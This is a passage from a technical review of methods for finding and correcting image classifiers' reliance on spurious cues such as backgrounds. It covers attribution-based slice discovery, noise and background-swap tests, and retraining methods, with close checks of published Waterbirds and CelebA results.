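The software also keeps separate totals for "core" and "spurious" and divides each by their sum at the end. Suppose an unannotated image lies 0.3 units from a spurious one and 0.5 units from a core one. The weights are 0.165 and 0.007, so the update rule above gives the image a spuriousness score of 0.165 / 0.172, or 0.96. If the map were twice as large, with distances of 0.6 and 1.0, the score would be above 0.9999. The scale of a UMAP map has no meaning, and such maps are often ten or more units across.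 Unless someone rescales the coordinates, most scores will be close to 0 or 1, depending on which annotation is nearer, and a score of 0.99 does not mean a 99% chance of a spurious correlation.

Xuan and colleagues state that a single annotation, core or spurious, is enough to produce scores for all the other slices. The standard software can't produce useful scores from one annotation. An older version of its source code, by Woolam and Upadhyay, creates a total only for the labels the user has supplied. If "spurious" is the only label, every image the calculation reaches gets a score of 1, because each total is divided by the sum of the totals. Graded scores need at least one labeled slice of each kind, and Zhou and colleagues likewise made sure that every class had a labeled point in their digit and text experiments. AttributionScanner may contain an extra rule that handles the first annotation,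 but a version rebuilt from the standard parts would need one core and one spurious annotation to give useful scores.

Large datasets need another change because the default setting stores a weight for every pair of images, which means 1.4 million weights for 1,199 images but 395 million for 19,867. The software can instead link each image only to its nearest neighbours, seven by default, which reduces the 395 million weights to about 139,000.

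A more serious limitation, which Xuan and colleagues raise, is that the method assumes core slices lie far from spurious ones. This assumption can fail when there are many classes. For example, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, must recognise both huskies and king penguins. Slices where the classifier relies on the husky's body or the penguin's body are both core, but they may lie far apart, and a spurious mark between them could give the penguins a high score. Xuan and colleagues plan to add the similarity between classes to the calculation.

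The same difficulty can arise with two classes, such as gulls and sparrows. Water and forest look very different, so a slice where the classifier relies on water may lie far from one where it relies on forest, although both are spurious. Slices where it relies on the birds themselves may also lie far apart, because gulls and sparrows look different too. Until someone checks the images, a spuriousness score is best treated as a suggestion about which slice to inspect next.

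### The Waterbirds case

In the Waterbirds test, the experts began with the least accurate slices. The tile and heatmaps for the worst one, slice 38, both pointed to water, so the experts marked it as spurious. The system then applied the same mark to nearby slices. When the experts checked these, they found that slice 41 also relied on water backgrounds.

Slice 32 lay elsewhere on the map and also had low accuracy, but its spuriousness score was high. Its heatmaps highlighted land. In the split view, many of its images were waterbirds that the classifier had labeled "landbird", as expected if the classifier treats forest as a sign of a landbird. The experts eventually marked six of the 46 slices as spurious: 38, 41, 32, 29, 4 and 10.

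The slices farthest from the marked ones had low spuriousness scores, and in two of them, slices 34 and 5, the heatmaps highlighted the birds. The classifier evidently didn't rely on the background for every image, which a single accuracy figure could not have shown.

The score for slice 32 is more informative if a core slice had already been marked. In Xuan and colleagues' main account, the experts mark only spurious slices before they reach slice 32, so the standard software would have given it a high score wherever it lay. In the caption to their illustration, a user marks slice 34 as core first. Only then would the score reflect that slice 32 was closer to the water slices than to the bird slice.

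The experts also asked why the classifier used the bird in slice 34 but the land in slice 32. The photographs in slice 32 had very similar backgrounds and very different birds, while the birds in slice 34 looked very similar. The experts concluded that features shared by many similar images become stronger, and that the birds in slice 34 were distinctive enough to overcome the bias.

The slices can't establish whether that is true. The system clusters images by the features the classifier used, so images classified by their land background will be grouped with similar land, whatever the birds are, and images classified by the bird will be grouped with similar birds. This pattern would appear even if the classifier had some other reason for using the bird. A fairer test would check whether the classifier still uses the bird when the species in slice 34 appears on other backgrounds.

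The balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set also make the search easier than usual. The classifier made 171 mistakes there, and the experts found slices 38 and 32 by looking for low accuracy. Clustering the errors alone might have led them to the same images, although it would not have highlighted the water.

Waterbirds includes background labels, so a simple count could also test whether people had interpreted these slices correctly, which is a matter of judgement with the heatmaps alone. If the classifier relies on water in slice 38, nearly all the images in that slice should have water backgrounds, and most of the misclassified ones should be landbirds.

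### The hair-colour case

The hair-colour classifier was right 98.03% of the time, so it is a better test of whether the method finds faults that don't show up in accuracy. The experts began with the mosaic, where two tiles on the left, for slices 22 and 5, showed grey hair. After confirming this with the heatmaps, they marked both slices as core. Many slices on the right, whose tiles showed no hair, then received higher spuriousness scores.

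Several of these slices had 100% accuracy. The heatmaps highlighted the mouth in slice 25 and the eyes in slice 14, and slice 2 showed the same kind of fault. The experts found these slices because the images in each one shared a highlighted region unrelated to hair.

It is still unclear whether the mouth determined the prediction. Most people in CelebA do not have grey hair, and a classifier may predict "not grey" because a face looks young, an impression that comes partly from the mouth and eyes. Xuan and colleagues later added noise to the highlighted regions and retrained the classifier, which tests the influence of those regions more directly than inspecting the heatmaps again.

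The experts next sorted the table by spuriousness and opened slice 35. It contained faces labelled "grey" that the classifier had called "not grey". The experts inspected them and found that the classifier was right and the labels were wrong. They found more wrong labels nearby, including some in slice 2. But slice 2 has a reported accuracy of 100%, so it shouldn't contain any faces where the classifier disagreed with the label. Rounding may explain the inconsistency.

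Finally, they sorted the slices by accuracy. Slice 44 had an accuracy of 72.41%. The smallest slice that can give this figure has 29 images, with 21 right and 8 wrong, so slice 44 may have been a small part of the dataset. Its tile showed only colourful patterns with no recognisable content, so the user needed the photographs. The heatmaps showed that the classifier was using the background behind the person.

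The experts marked five of the 50 slices as spurious: 25, 14, 2, 44 and 26. Three of these were among the slices that the classifier labeled with perfect accuracy. This is the strongest result in either case study, because a search for errors would have missed those three.

### The study with ten experts

The experts were ten machine learning practitioners who had not seen the system before and were not co-authors. Six had more than five years of experience, two had three to five, and two had one to three. They thought aloud while working through both case studies, then discussed the system and filled in a questionnaire with a seven-point scale.

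Eight of the ten users strongly agreed that the system helps to validate models. All ten were confident in what they had found and said they would use the system again. Six said that spreading annotations had saved them effort.

Nine participants agreed or strongly agreed that the summary images helped, but two were neutral or somewhat doubtful that they could understand a slice from its summary image alone. Eight strongly agreed that the images worked in combination with the other views. This fits what happened with slice 44.

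One expert asked for the split view to use plain words instead of abbreviations, suggesting "label: waterbirds; prediction: landbirds" in place of "TN" (true negative). The suggested wording describes an error, so it doesn't match "true negative", and this mistake supports the request.

The study shows that experienced people can learn the system and like it, but not that they reach more correct conclusions with it, or reach them faster, than they would by browsing heatmaps or misclassified images. Testing this would require a comparison group and a way to mark the conclusions right or wrong.

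*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of this kind on two other slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot. The researchers showed 15 people a total of 40 slices from a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. For each slice, participants saw 20 images and described in words where they thought the model did badly. As a baseline, participants also saw random samples of the images the model got wrong.

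The researchers then checked the 180 descriptions on other images. For each one, they used CLIP to find photographs that might fit, picked out up to 40 that did, and compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the same object. They counted a description as correct if accuracy on the matching photographs was lower by more than a set margin.

People were correct more often with slices from the two methods than with random errors, so the slices helped. But the number of images that fitted a description had no significant association with whether it was correct. For example, a participant could see 20 photographs of stop signs in snow, conclude that snow was the problem, and be wrong because the model did just as well on other snowy signs. Participants also often drew different conclusions from the same slice.

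These results don't apply directly to AttributionScanner. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' study had to guess what the images had in common, whereas a heatmap narrows the guess to a region. But people can still interpret a highlighted region in several ways. A patch of lake might affect the classifier's prediction because of its colour, its texture or the horizon behind it, and experts could each be confident in a different explanation.

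## Confirming a background cue and retraining the classifier

Editing the photographs can settle some of these disagreements. If a classifier relies on the lake, replacing the lake should change its answers, and if it relies only on the lake's colour, recolouring the water should be enough to change them. Without such an edit, a slice whose heatmaps fall on the background only suggests what the classifier uses.

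The predicted label doesn't have to change for the test to find something. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare the score of the originally predicted class before and after the edit:

Δ = y(original image) − y(edited image)

A positive Δ means that the cue supported the prediction. Removing the lake from a photo of a duck can greatly lower the "waterbird" score without changing the predicted label. In a network with two class scores, the difference between them is again the better choice for y.

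### Swapping the background

To swap a background, a program cuts out the bird along its outline and pastes it onto another scene at the same size and position, so only the scene changes. In slice 38, where the experts thought the classifier used water, an auditor would move the landbirds from water to forest. If the experts were right, many of the classifier's predictions should change from "waterbird" to "landbird".

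The auditor should also move each bird to a different water scene. If that changes as many predictions as moving the birds to land, the cause is the editing or the particular photograph, not the difference between water and land.

Swapping backgrounds disturbs little else in Waterbirds images, because each one is already a bird pasted onto a scene. In an ordinary photograph, cutting out a duck removes its reflection and the ripples around it, and a rough outline keeps a rim of the old lake. Wang and Lu discard image pairs in which the edit failed, changed other content or left conspicuous marks. They also keep only pairs where Δ is above a threshold, so their analysis of these pairs covers only images where the cue is known to matter and can't be used to estimate how common such images are.

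In their Waterbirds results, averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, removing the background cue from the input raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 85.7%. Accuracy on images whose background agreed with the label fell from 98.1% to 93.0%. A clumsy edit alone could explain the fall, since damaged images are harder to classify. The rise is hard to explain that way, so gains on birds in unusual surroundings are better evidence that the background had been misleading the classifier.

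### Keeping only the bird

An auditor without suitable replacement scenes can paint over the background with a flat colour. This also keeps the bird's pixels fixed, but the result looks unlike anything in the training data. If accuracy drops, the classifier may have relied on the scene, or the unfamiliar fill may have caused the errors. Trying several fills helps to distinguish these causes, since a real dependence on the scene should lower accuracy with all of them.

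The reverse test removes the object and keeps only the scene. Painting over a gull along its exact outline leaves a gull-shaped hole that the classifier can use as a cue. Covering it with a rectangle hides the shape but also some of the scene. Using a program to fill the hole with plausible water avoids both problems, as long as the generated water doesn't contain new cues.

A developer could go further and both train and run the classifier only on cut-out birds. Roder and Schweighofer decided against this because a program would then have to cut out the bird reliably in every new photograph, and this extra step would slow each prediction.

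### Adding noise to the bird or the scene

Noise disturbs a region without removing it. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) used about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with hand-drawn object outlines. They added Gaussian noise to either the object or the background, at seven strengths with ten random draws each, and compared the losses in accuracy.

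Adding noise to a region keeps the layout of the picture fixed, and at low strength most of the content remains visible. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) argues that noise in a region the model does not use should have no effect, so a loss of accuracy shows that the model uses the region. This is slightly too strong, because noise has its own texture, and a network that ignores water may still respond to the noise. Each cell of a late layer also draws on a wide area of the image, so noise beside a bird can spoil the features computed for the bird.

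The size of the region also matters. If a bird fills 6 of 49 cells, equally strong noise on the background has about 2.7 times the overall magnitude (the square root of the summed squares) of noise on the bird. Moayeri and colleagues repeated their analysis with noise of equal overall magnitude and got similar results.

Most models in the study were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, but for images of birds and ships, the models were often more sensitive to background noise. All the models had at least 90% accuracy on clean images. A bird classifier that reacts to background noise is therefore fairly normal, and an auditor should compare a suspect slice with other slices from the same classifier before calling it unusual.

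Two accuracies summarise the noise test, and their names are easy to mix up:

- Core accuracy is accuracy with noise on everything except the core features. On Waterbirds, the scene is noisy and the bird is clear.
- Spurious accuracy is accuracy with noise on the core features. The bird is noisy and the scene is clear.

A classifier that uses the bird should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. The gap between them is small in a network that tolerates noise well everywhere, even if it uses the bird. Relative core sensitivity (RCS), which Singla and colleagues adapted from a measure by Moayeri and colleagues, corrects for this by dividing the gap by the largest gap possible at that average accuracy:

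RCS = (core accuracy − spurious accuracy) / (2 × min(a, 1 − a))

Here a is the mean of the two accuracies, as a fraction. The measure ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the bird. Xuan and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, which excludes classifiers with negative values, the ones an auditor would worry about most.

When a is above one half, the formula reduces to something simpler. If the classifier makes E_bird errors with noise on the bird and E_scene errors with noise on the scene, then

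RCS = (E_bird − E_scene) / (E_bird + E_scene)

RCS depends only on how the errors are split between the two conditions. A classifier with 30 errors under one condition and 10 under the other has an RCS of 0.5, whether it was tested on 100 images or 10,000.

### Removing a cue inside the network

*Inference Dynamics* finds that image classifiers keep using a visual cue when it is removed inside the network, after the early layers have already processed it. This is less of a problem for all these tests than the paper's subtitle, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", suggests.

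Wang and Lu run a classifier twice, on the original image and on a matched image without the cue. At a chosen layer, they take the internal values at the cue's location from the run without the cue and insert them into the original run. The remaining layers then compute a new score. They repeat this for each layer separately and calculate

W = (original score − score after the replacement) / Δ

W is 1 if the replacement has the same effect as editing the image and 0 if it has no effect. A second measure is the share of the internal difference between the two runs that is still at the cue's location.

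In 84.7% of the image pairs in the Waterbirds tests with ResNet-50, the difference spread beyond the background before W fell. In 90.8% of pairs, W eventually fell below a threshold and stayed there for several layers, which Wang and Lu call evidence lock-in. The median onset of lock-in was 61% of the way through ResNet-50 and 57% of the way through the vision transformer. On UrbanCars, a dataset of cars with misleading backgrounds and nearby objects, the medians were 66% and 62%.

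The results don't undermine the image-editing tests, because editing the photograph removes the cue before it reaches the network. They are a bigger problem for heatmaps taken from the last layer. In ResNet-50, the score is an average over the cells of that layer, so W there equals the share of the background's effect that arrives through the background cells. If W is near zero, nearly all of the effect arrives through the cells over the bird. A heatmap could then highlight the duck even though the lake determined the classification.

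Wang and Lu also built a correction called Evidence Reset, which does not change the classifier's weights. For each image, a small added network picks a layer before lock-in and replaces the values at the cue's location with estimates of what they would have been without the cue. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 75.8% to 93.8%, while average accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.3%. Correcting every image at the best single layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. The method needs a mask of the cue for every new image, so the cue must already be known.

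One of Wang and Lu's other measures is harder to interpret. It divides the distance between the corrected and cue-free predictions by the same distance before correction. An uncorrected classifier should therefore score exactly 1, but they list 0.89 for ordinary training on Waterbirds. The accuracy figures do not depend on this measure.

### Training on swapped backgrounds

Once an edit has confirmed the cue, a developer can use the same kind of edit to retrain the classifier. Roder and Schweighofer automate this in a method called AutoBackSwap, which has three parts:

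1. A small network learns to separate birds from backgrounds. People prepare its training data by marking which squares of a 16 by 16 grid contain the bird, in 287 images.
2. An image-generating network fills the hole that each bird leaves in its background.
3. During training, the program pastes each bird onto a randomly chosen background, after resizing, shifting and rotating the bird.

The method does not need background labels. The program picks "waterbird" or "landbird" at random and then takes a background from any training image with that label. Because the two classes mostly have different backgrounds, each bird is placed on water about half the time.

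Roder and Schweighofer trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the full Waterbirds dataset and on a version without the 240 training images that have an unusual background. They ran each method five times.

| Method | Worst group, all training images | Worst group, without the 240 images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| With heavy image distortion and mixing | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Last layer retrained on group-balanced images | 90.7% | 15.1% |
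| Earlier masking method with exact bird outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | above 92.7% | 92.2% |

Retraining the last layer works well when the data include some waterbirds on land, but fails when there are none because there are no such images to balance the data with. AutoBackSwap creates the missing combinations. Unlike the slices alone, it can also show whether the classifier failed on waterbirds on land because of the land or because those birds are hard to recognise. With the same birds and labels but shuffled scenes, a ResNet-50 classified more than 90% of them correctly.

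Some of the gain may come from resizing and rotating the birds. A run that made the same changes to the birds but kept their original backgrounds would isolate the effect of the background swap. Heavy distortion of the whole image made results worse, so extra variety is unlikely to explain the rise from 33.4% to 92.2%.

Mask quality mattered more than the quality of the invented backgrounds. Filling each hole with the image's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points compared with the generating network. Gaussian noise and a fixed colour did worst. Masks that included too much of the scene did little harm, but masks that counted a square as bird only if the bird filled it completely caused a sharp drop. These masks leave the bird's edges in the background. Cutting out a duck with a Grad-CAM map that highlights only its head would cause the same kind of error.

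Results on other datasets were mixed. On Spawrious, a set of computer-generated images of dogs in six settings, AutoBackSwap had the best score in nine of twelve comparisons. Its worst-group accuracy in the easiest condition was 88.9%, just below the 89.1% from ordinary training, but in the hardest condition it reached 64.3%, compared with 51.3%. On synthetic vehicle images that Roder and Schweighofer made, ordinary training scored 9.5% and AutoBackSwap scored 87.2%, or 90.1% with exact outlines.

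Background swapping only helps if the cue is in the background, so it would not help the hair-colour classifier that looked at mouths. AttributionScanner uses a method that can target any region, and some other systems retrain with group labels inferred from attribution maps.

### Core Risk Minimization

Singla and colleagues proposed Core Risk Minimization (CoRM), which trains a classifier to give the right answer while noise covers everything but the core features. For an image x with label t, it minimises the average of

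loss(f(x + z × (1 − c)), t)

The mask c is 1 on core pixels and 0 elsewhere, z is Gaussian noise, and f is the classifier. Core pixels stay clean because 1 − c is zero there. If nobody knows where the core features are, setting c to 1 everywhere removes all the noise, which makes this the same as ordinary training. Singla and colleagues wanted this fallback because a spurious feature is sometimes the only evidence available. For example, the glare of a flame can hide a matchstick, but the flame is still evidence that one is there.

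Their masks come from a separate network, trained to resist small malicious changes to images. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took the five features of this network that best predicted the class and had five crowdworkers judge whether each feature showed the object itself, another object or the background. The workers labeled 4,370 features as core and 630 as spurious.

Networks overfitted to the noise and lost accuracy on clean images. Leaving the noise out of randomly chosen batches reduced this problem. Singla and colleagues also penalised the classifier for sensitivity to pixels outside the core. With both techniques, a ResNet-50's core accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.9% and its RCS from 0.62 to 0.76, while clean accuracy rose by about half a point. They ran each experiment four times. With noise alone, core accuracy averaged 59.2%, with a spread of 6.4 points either way,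 so a single run can differ quite a lot from the average.

Xuan and colleagues changed the recipe because they had no core masks. They take the images in slices marked as spurious and put the noise where the Grad-CAM map is bright:

x' = x + m × z

Here m is the attribution map, enlarged to the size of the image. For a slice where the classifier relies on water, the noise falls mostly on the water. The program replaces the originals with the noisy images, leaves images in the other slices unchanged, and retrains the classifier.

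The change saves a great deal of labelling, but the classifier could learn to rely on the noise itself. Singla and colleagues' version can add noise to any image, whereas AttributionScanner adds it only to some slices, and a slice may contain mostly one label. If most of the noisy images were waterbirds, the classifier could learn to associate noise with the waterbird label. Adding similar noise to the same number of images from each class would prevent this.

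### The retraining results on Waterbirds

Xuan and colleagues compared the original classifier with two retrained ones. One received noise only in the six slices that the experts had marked as spurious, and the other in the slices picked out by the propagated spuriousness scores. The last two rows are calculated from the accuracies, each of which corresponds to a whole number of correctly classified images out of 1,199 in the validation set.

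| | Baseline | Annotated slices | Propagated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.74% | 89.57% | 90.41% |
| Core accuracy | 82.99% | 86.41% | 87.41% |
| Spurious accuracy | 82.83% | 79.82% | 77.90% |
| RCS | 0.005 | 0.195 | 0.274 |
| Net correct answers lost to noise on spurious regions | 33 | 38 | 36 |
| Net correct answers lost to noise on core regions | 35 | 117 | 150 |

The final RCS is right. The mean of 0.8741 and 0.7790 is 0.8265, so

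RCS = (0.8741 − 0.7790) / (2 × 0.1735) = 0.274

The error counts give the same result. The classifier made 265 errors with noise on the core regions and 151 with noise on the spurious regions, and the difference divided by the total is 114 / 416, or 0.274. The baseline's printed spurious accuracy, 82.82901%, seems to be a misprint because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of images. Swapping two digits gives 82.81902%, which corresponds to 993 correctly classified images and reproduces the published RCS.

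The baseline's RCS of 0.005 therefore comes from a difference of two images. Noise on the bird reduced performance almost exactly as much as noise on the scene, which is consistent with a classifier that uses both.

After retraining, the classifier depended much more on the regions counted as core. Noise in those regions reduced correct answers by 35 for the baseline and by 150 for the last classifier. Noise in the spurious regions did about as much harm as before, reducing correct answers by 36 instead of 33. Core accuracy rose by 4.4 points, mainly because clean accuracy rose by 4.7. By this measure, the classifier used the bird more after retraining but still relied on the scene about as much as before.

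The hair-colour results are similar. RCS rose from 0.068 to 0.369, although clean accuracy barely changed, from 98.03% to 98.08%. The printed baseline core accuracy of 97.21% would make the baseline RCS negative. A core accuracy of 97.92% gives the published RCS exactly, so the table probably omits a digit, and the true gain in core accuracy was probably about a quarter of a percentage point. The final RCS is higher than on Waterbirds even though the gap between core and spurious accuracy is only 2.1 points, compared with 9.5. RCS is more useful for comparing versions of one classifier than for comparing classifiers on different tasks.

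### How far to trust these results

All the noise scores depend on masks that separate core from spurious regions, but Xuan and colleagues do not say how they made the masks. For Waterbirds, the dataset's exact bird outlines would be a good choice. CelebA's standard release has no hair outlines, so its masks must have come from another source.

If the masks came from the Grad-CAM maps used to find the problem, the test would be partly circular. Suppose the original classifier used a lake and its map highlighted the lake. After retraining with noise on the lake, the classifier might switch to the trees along the shore. Testing with noise on the lake again would show an improvement, although the classifier still used the background. Computing new maps for each classifier would not solve this, since the noise would fall in different places and the scores would not be comparable. Singla and colleagues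 avoided the problem by taking their masks from a network they were not testing. They also widened the core masks by up to 30 pixels on each side, because the originals often missed part of the object.

Xuan and colleagues also show Grad-CAM heatmaps in which the highlighted area shifts from the background to the bird after retraining. These are encouraging, but they are only examples, and the original diagnosis relied on the same kind of map.

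The clean accuracies do not depend on masks and are the strongest evidence. The validation set has evenly split backgrounds, so a classifier that relied on the scene would make many errors there. The retrained classifier made 115 errors, down from 171. However, neither table reports worst-group accuracy, which could vary widely for the same average accuracy. If all 115 errors were among the 133 waterbirds on land, that group's accuracy would be 14%, and if they were spread evenly across the validation set, it would be about 90%.

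The baseline was also weak, only eight points above a program that always answers "landbird". The repaired classifier reached 90.41%, still below the 93.6% that Roder and Schweighofer's ordinarily trained ResNet-50s averaged on the Waterbirds test set, which has nearly the same mix of groups. Part of the repaired classifier's gain could come from additional training. Retraining for equally long without noise would test this, and retraining with noise in randomly chosen slices would show whether the experts' choices mattered.

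Xuan and colleagues report one figure for each classifier and no spread across repeated runs. The classifier retrained with the propagated scores beat the one retrained with the experts' annotations by ten images on clean accuracy and twelve on core accuracy. Another random start could plausibly reverse these differences. The larger gains over the baseline are less likely to be reversed, but they were also measured on the validation images. If the experts searched those same images for faulty slices, their choice of what to fix was already fitted to the images used to evaluate the repair.

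A better check would be easy with Waterbirds. Its 5,794 test images have background labels, so running each classifier on them once would give its accuracy for all four combinations of bird type and background. The images also have exact bird outlines, which could be used to swap the backgrounds and test whether the retrained classifier's prediction still changes when the bird stays the same.

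## Other ways to group images by attribution

An attribution-weighted embedding keeps the features from the regions that a classifier used but discards their locations. A program can instead compare the attribution maps directly or pass the highlighted parts of each image to a second model. People can also judge a few maps and have a program extend their judgments to the rest. The best choice depends mostly on whether the spurious cue appears in the same place across images and how many images contain it.

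### Clustering whole maps with SpRAy

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, groups images whose attribution maps look alike. The maps usually come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the class score and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the units in proportion to what each contributed. A unit that supplied three quarters of the next unit's input receives three quarters of that unit's share of the score. The shares that reach the pixels add up to the class score. Some are negative, so an LRP map also shows evidence against the class, which Grad-CAM sets to zero.

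Delzer and Bender set out how SpRAy clusters the maps h_1 to h_n:

1. Link each map to its nearest neighbours and give each link a weight that falls with distance: s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²). All other pairs get a weight of 0. The weights form a matrix S, which is the similarity graph.
2. Add up each row of S and put the totals on the diagonal of a matrix D.
3. Compute the graph Laplacian, L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix.
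4. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues and place them side by side as columns. Row i now describes image i by k numbers.
5. Cluster the rows with k-means or another standard algorithm.

The matrix D⁻¹S has the same form as the matrix T in label spreading, so each row adds up to 1. If L has an eigenvector v with an eigenvalue of 0, then D⁻¹S v = v, so each image's value in v equals the weighted average of its neighbours' values. Suppose three images have a watermark and two don't, and the similarity is 1 within each group, including between each image and itself, and 0 between the groups. The condition holds when the watermarked images have a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0, or the reverse. The five eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1.

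The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two clusters. In real data, weak links join the clusters, so the small eigenvalues are only close to 0 and the jump is less clear. Choosing the number of clusters by the largest jump is called the eigengap heuristic.

### Where the cue is, or what it is

SpRAy and attribution-weighted embeddings can group the same images in completely different ways. Suppose the classifier used only one cell of each of the earlier idealised four-cell pictures, where a bird cell holds (1, 0) and a water cell holds (0, 1).

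| Cells the classifier used | Cosine similarity of the maps | Cosine similarity of the weighted embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Bird at top left, same bird at bottom right | 0 | 1 |
| Bird at top left, water at top left | 1 | 0 |

SpRAy suits cues that always appear in the same place, such as the copyright tag in the corner of the horse photographs. A lake can be on any side of a duck, and a forest can fill the same part of the frame as a lake, so weighted embeddings suit background scenes better.

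Shrinking the maps makes position matter less. *ExMap*, which also clusters LRP maps, tests sizes from 224 by 224 down to 3 by 3. On the smallest grid, a bird can move some way across the picture without changing the map much. But shrinking a map adds no information about what was in the highlighted area.

Taking the scores from a deeper layer does. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, LRP gives every channel in every cell its own score, and these scores record both where the evidence was and which pattern supplied it. If the program ignores the constant b, the score for channel k in one cell is w_k F_ijk / N. Adding up the cells gives one number per channel:

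r_k = w_k × (1/N) Σ_ij F_ijk

Like a weighted embedding, this list has 2,048 numbers and ignores position. But a weighted embedding includes every feature of a highlighted cell, even those the output layer multiplies by 0, and this list avoids that weakness. For example, if a cell has a value of 1 in both the bird and water channels, and the output layer multiplies them by 0 and 3, the weighted embedding is (1, 1) but the channel scores are (0, 3). Clustering r_k may therefore work better for cues that share a cell with the object.

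### Turning clusters into labels for retraining

ExMap uses its clusters directly as labels, without the human inspection that AttributionScanner relies on. It applies spectral clustering to the maps of all validation images together and sets the number of clusters with the eigengap heuristic. It then combines each cluster with each class. For example, two clusters and two classes, landbirds and waterbirds, give four inferred groups.

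Any training method that needs group labels can use these groups. ExMap mainly uses deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits only the last layer of the trained network. DFR fits this layer separately on 20 random samples, each with the same number of images from every group, and averages the resulting weights.

The closest alternative is GEORGE, a 2020 method by Sohoni and colleagues that reduces ordinary embeddings with UMAP and then clusters them. AttributionScanner does almost the same but starts from weighted embeddings. The table shows worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 classifiers. UrbanCars appears in two versions, one where only the background is misleading and one where only a nearby object is.

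| | Waterbirds | CelebA, blond hair | UrbanCars, background | UrbanCars, object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.8% | 41.1% | 55.6% | 50.8% |
| DFR with true group labels | 92.1% | 86.9% | 77.5% | 84.7% |
| DFR with GEORGE's labels | 91.7% | 83.3% | 69.1% | 76.9% |
| DFR with ExMap's labels | 92.6% | 84.4% | 71.4% | 79.2% |

(ExMap's main results give 92.5% for Waterbirds, and its later comparisons give 92.6%.)

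On Waterbirds, ExMap's inferred labels did as well as the true ones. Replacing spectral clustering with k-means changed the result by 0.1 points. Just Train Twice (JTT), which retrains a network with extra weight on the images it first got wrong, reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% with ExMap's labels and 86.7% with the true ones.

These results don't show that the clusters matched the true groups. DFR retrains on validation images, which in Waterbirds already have balanced backgrounds. Even if ExMap had assigned cluster labels at random, equal-sized samples from the four inferred groups would have contained both backgrounds in roughly equal numbers. Running DFR with random cluster labels would show how much the maps contributed.

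The CelebA result is better evidence because CelebA's validation set is skewed like its training set, with 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women. Random clusters would leave the blond images 94% female, so a method has to find the blond men to balance the sexes. Some of the gain could still come from sampling blond and non-blond people equally.

Over five runs, the lead over GEORGE was only 0.8 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA, with standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.5. Clustering the ordinary embedding did nearly as well, as expected if training has already strengthened the cue in that embedding.

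The ExMap paper reports a larger difference on the Waterbirds test set with the background removed from every image. This test measured average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy.

| | Usual images | Bird only | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.1% | 44.2% | 53.9 |
| DFR with true group labels | 94.6% | 64.7% | 29.9 |
| DFR with GEORGE's labels | 96.5% | 73.2% | 23.3 |
| DFR with ExMap's labels | 96.0% | 78.5% | 17.5 |

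I wouldn't read the last column as a measure of how well each classifier recognises birds. A program that always answers "landbird" would get about 78% of these images right, almost the same as the best classifier in the table. Blank backgrounds are unfamiliar to all four classifiers, and part of the difference between them may come from which class each predicts by default on such images. Separate accuracies for waterbirds and landbirds would show whether it does.

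ExMap has a clearer advantage when the data contain two cues. On the full UrbanCars dataset, an ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy fell by 69.0 points when both the background and the nearby object were unusual for the car. Retraining with GEORGE's labels reduced the fall to 63.4 points, while ExMap's labels reduced it to 30.7. With true labels for both cues, the fall was 14.2 points.

When DFR used true labels for the background alone, the loss caused by an unusual object rose from 14.2 points to 29.2. GEORGE's labels raised it slightly, to 15.4, whereas ExMap's lowered it to 9.9. These results favour attribution over plain features, but ExMap's experiments don't include weighted embeddings, which could do better or worse than whole maps.

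Some pictures remained difficult after retraining. ExMap's examples of errors on Waterbirds include photographs that show the bird with people or other birds.

### An independent test of SpRAy's labels

Delzer and Bender tested inferred labels under much harder conditions than Waterbirds offers. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers from scratch on five tasks:

| Dataset | What the classifier should detect | Spurious cue |
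|---|---|---|
| Squares (computer-generated) | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | A smile | Opacity of a watermark in the corner |
| CelebA Blond | Blond hair | Sex |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer metastases in tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of every dataset except Follicles, each with 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class lacked the cue and 98% of the other class had it, so the four groups held 490, 10, 10 and 490 images. In the asymmetric version, the cue appeared in half of one class and 2% of the other, so the groups held 250, 250, 490 and 10 images. Each 10-image group had only eight training images and two validation images. Follicles kept its natural mixture, in which 83% of the immature follicles were small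 and 80% of the growing ones were large.

The classifiers learned the cues thoroughly. On symmetric Squares, validation accuracy was 97.5%, but worst-group accuracy on the test images was 1.8%.

Delzer and Bender then tried five repairs, including DFR. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues' paper, gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the cue and removes it, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) needs no group labels. It edits each image until the classifier changes its prediction, and a teacher checks whether the true class has also changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. The teacher here was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert.

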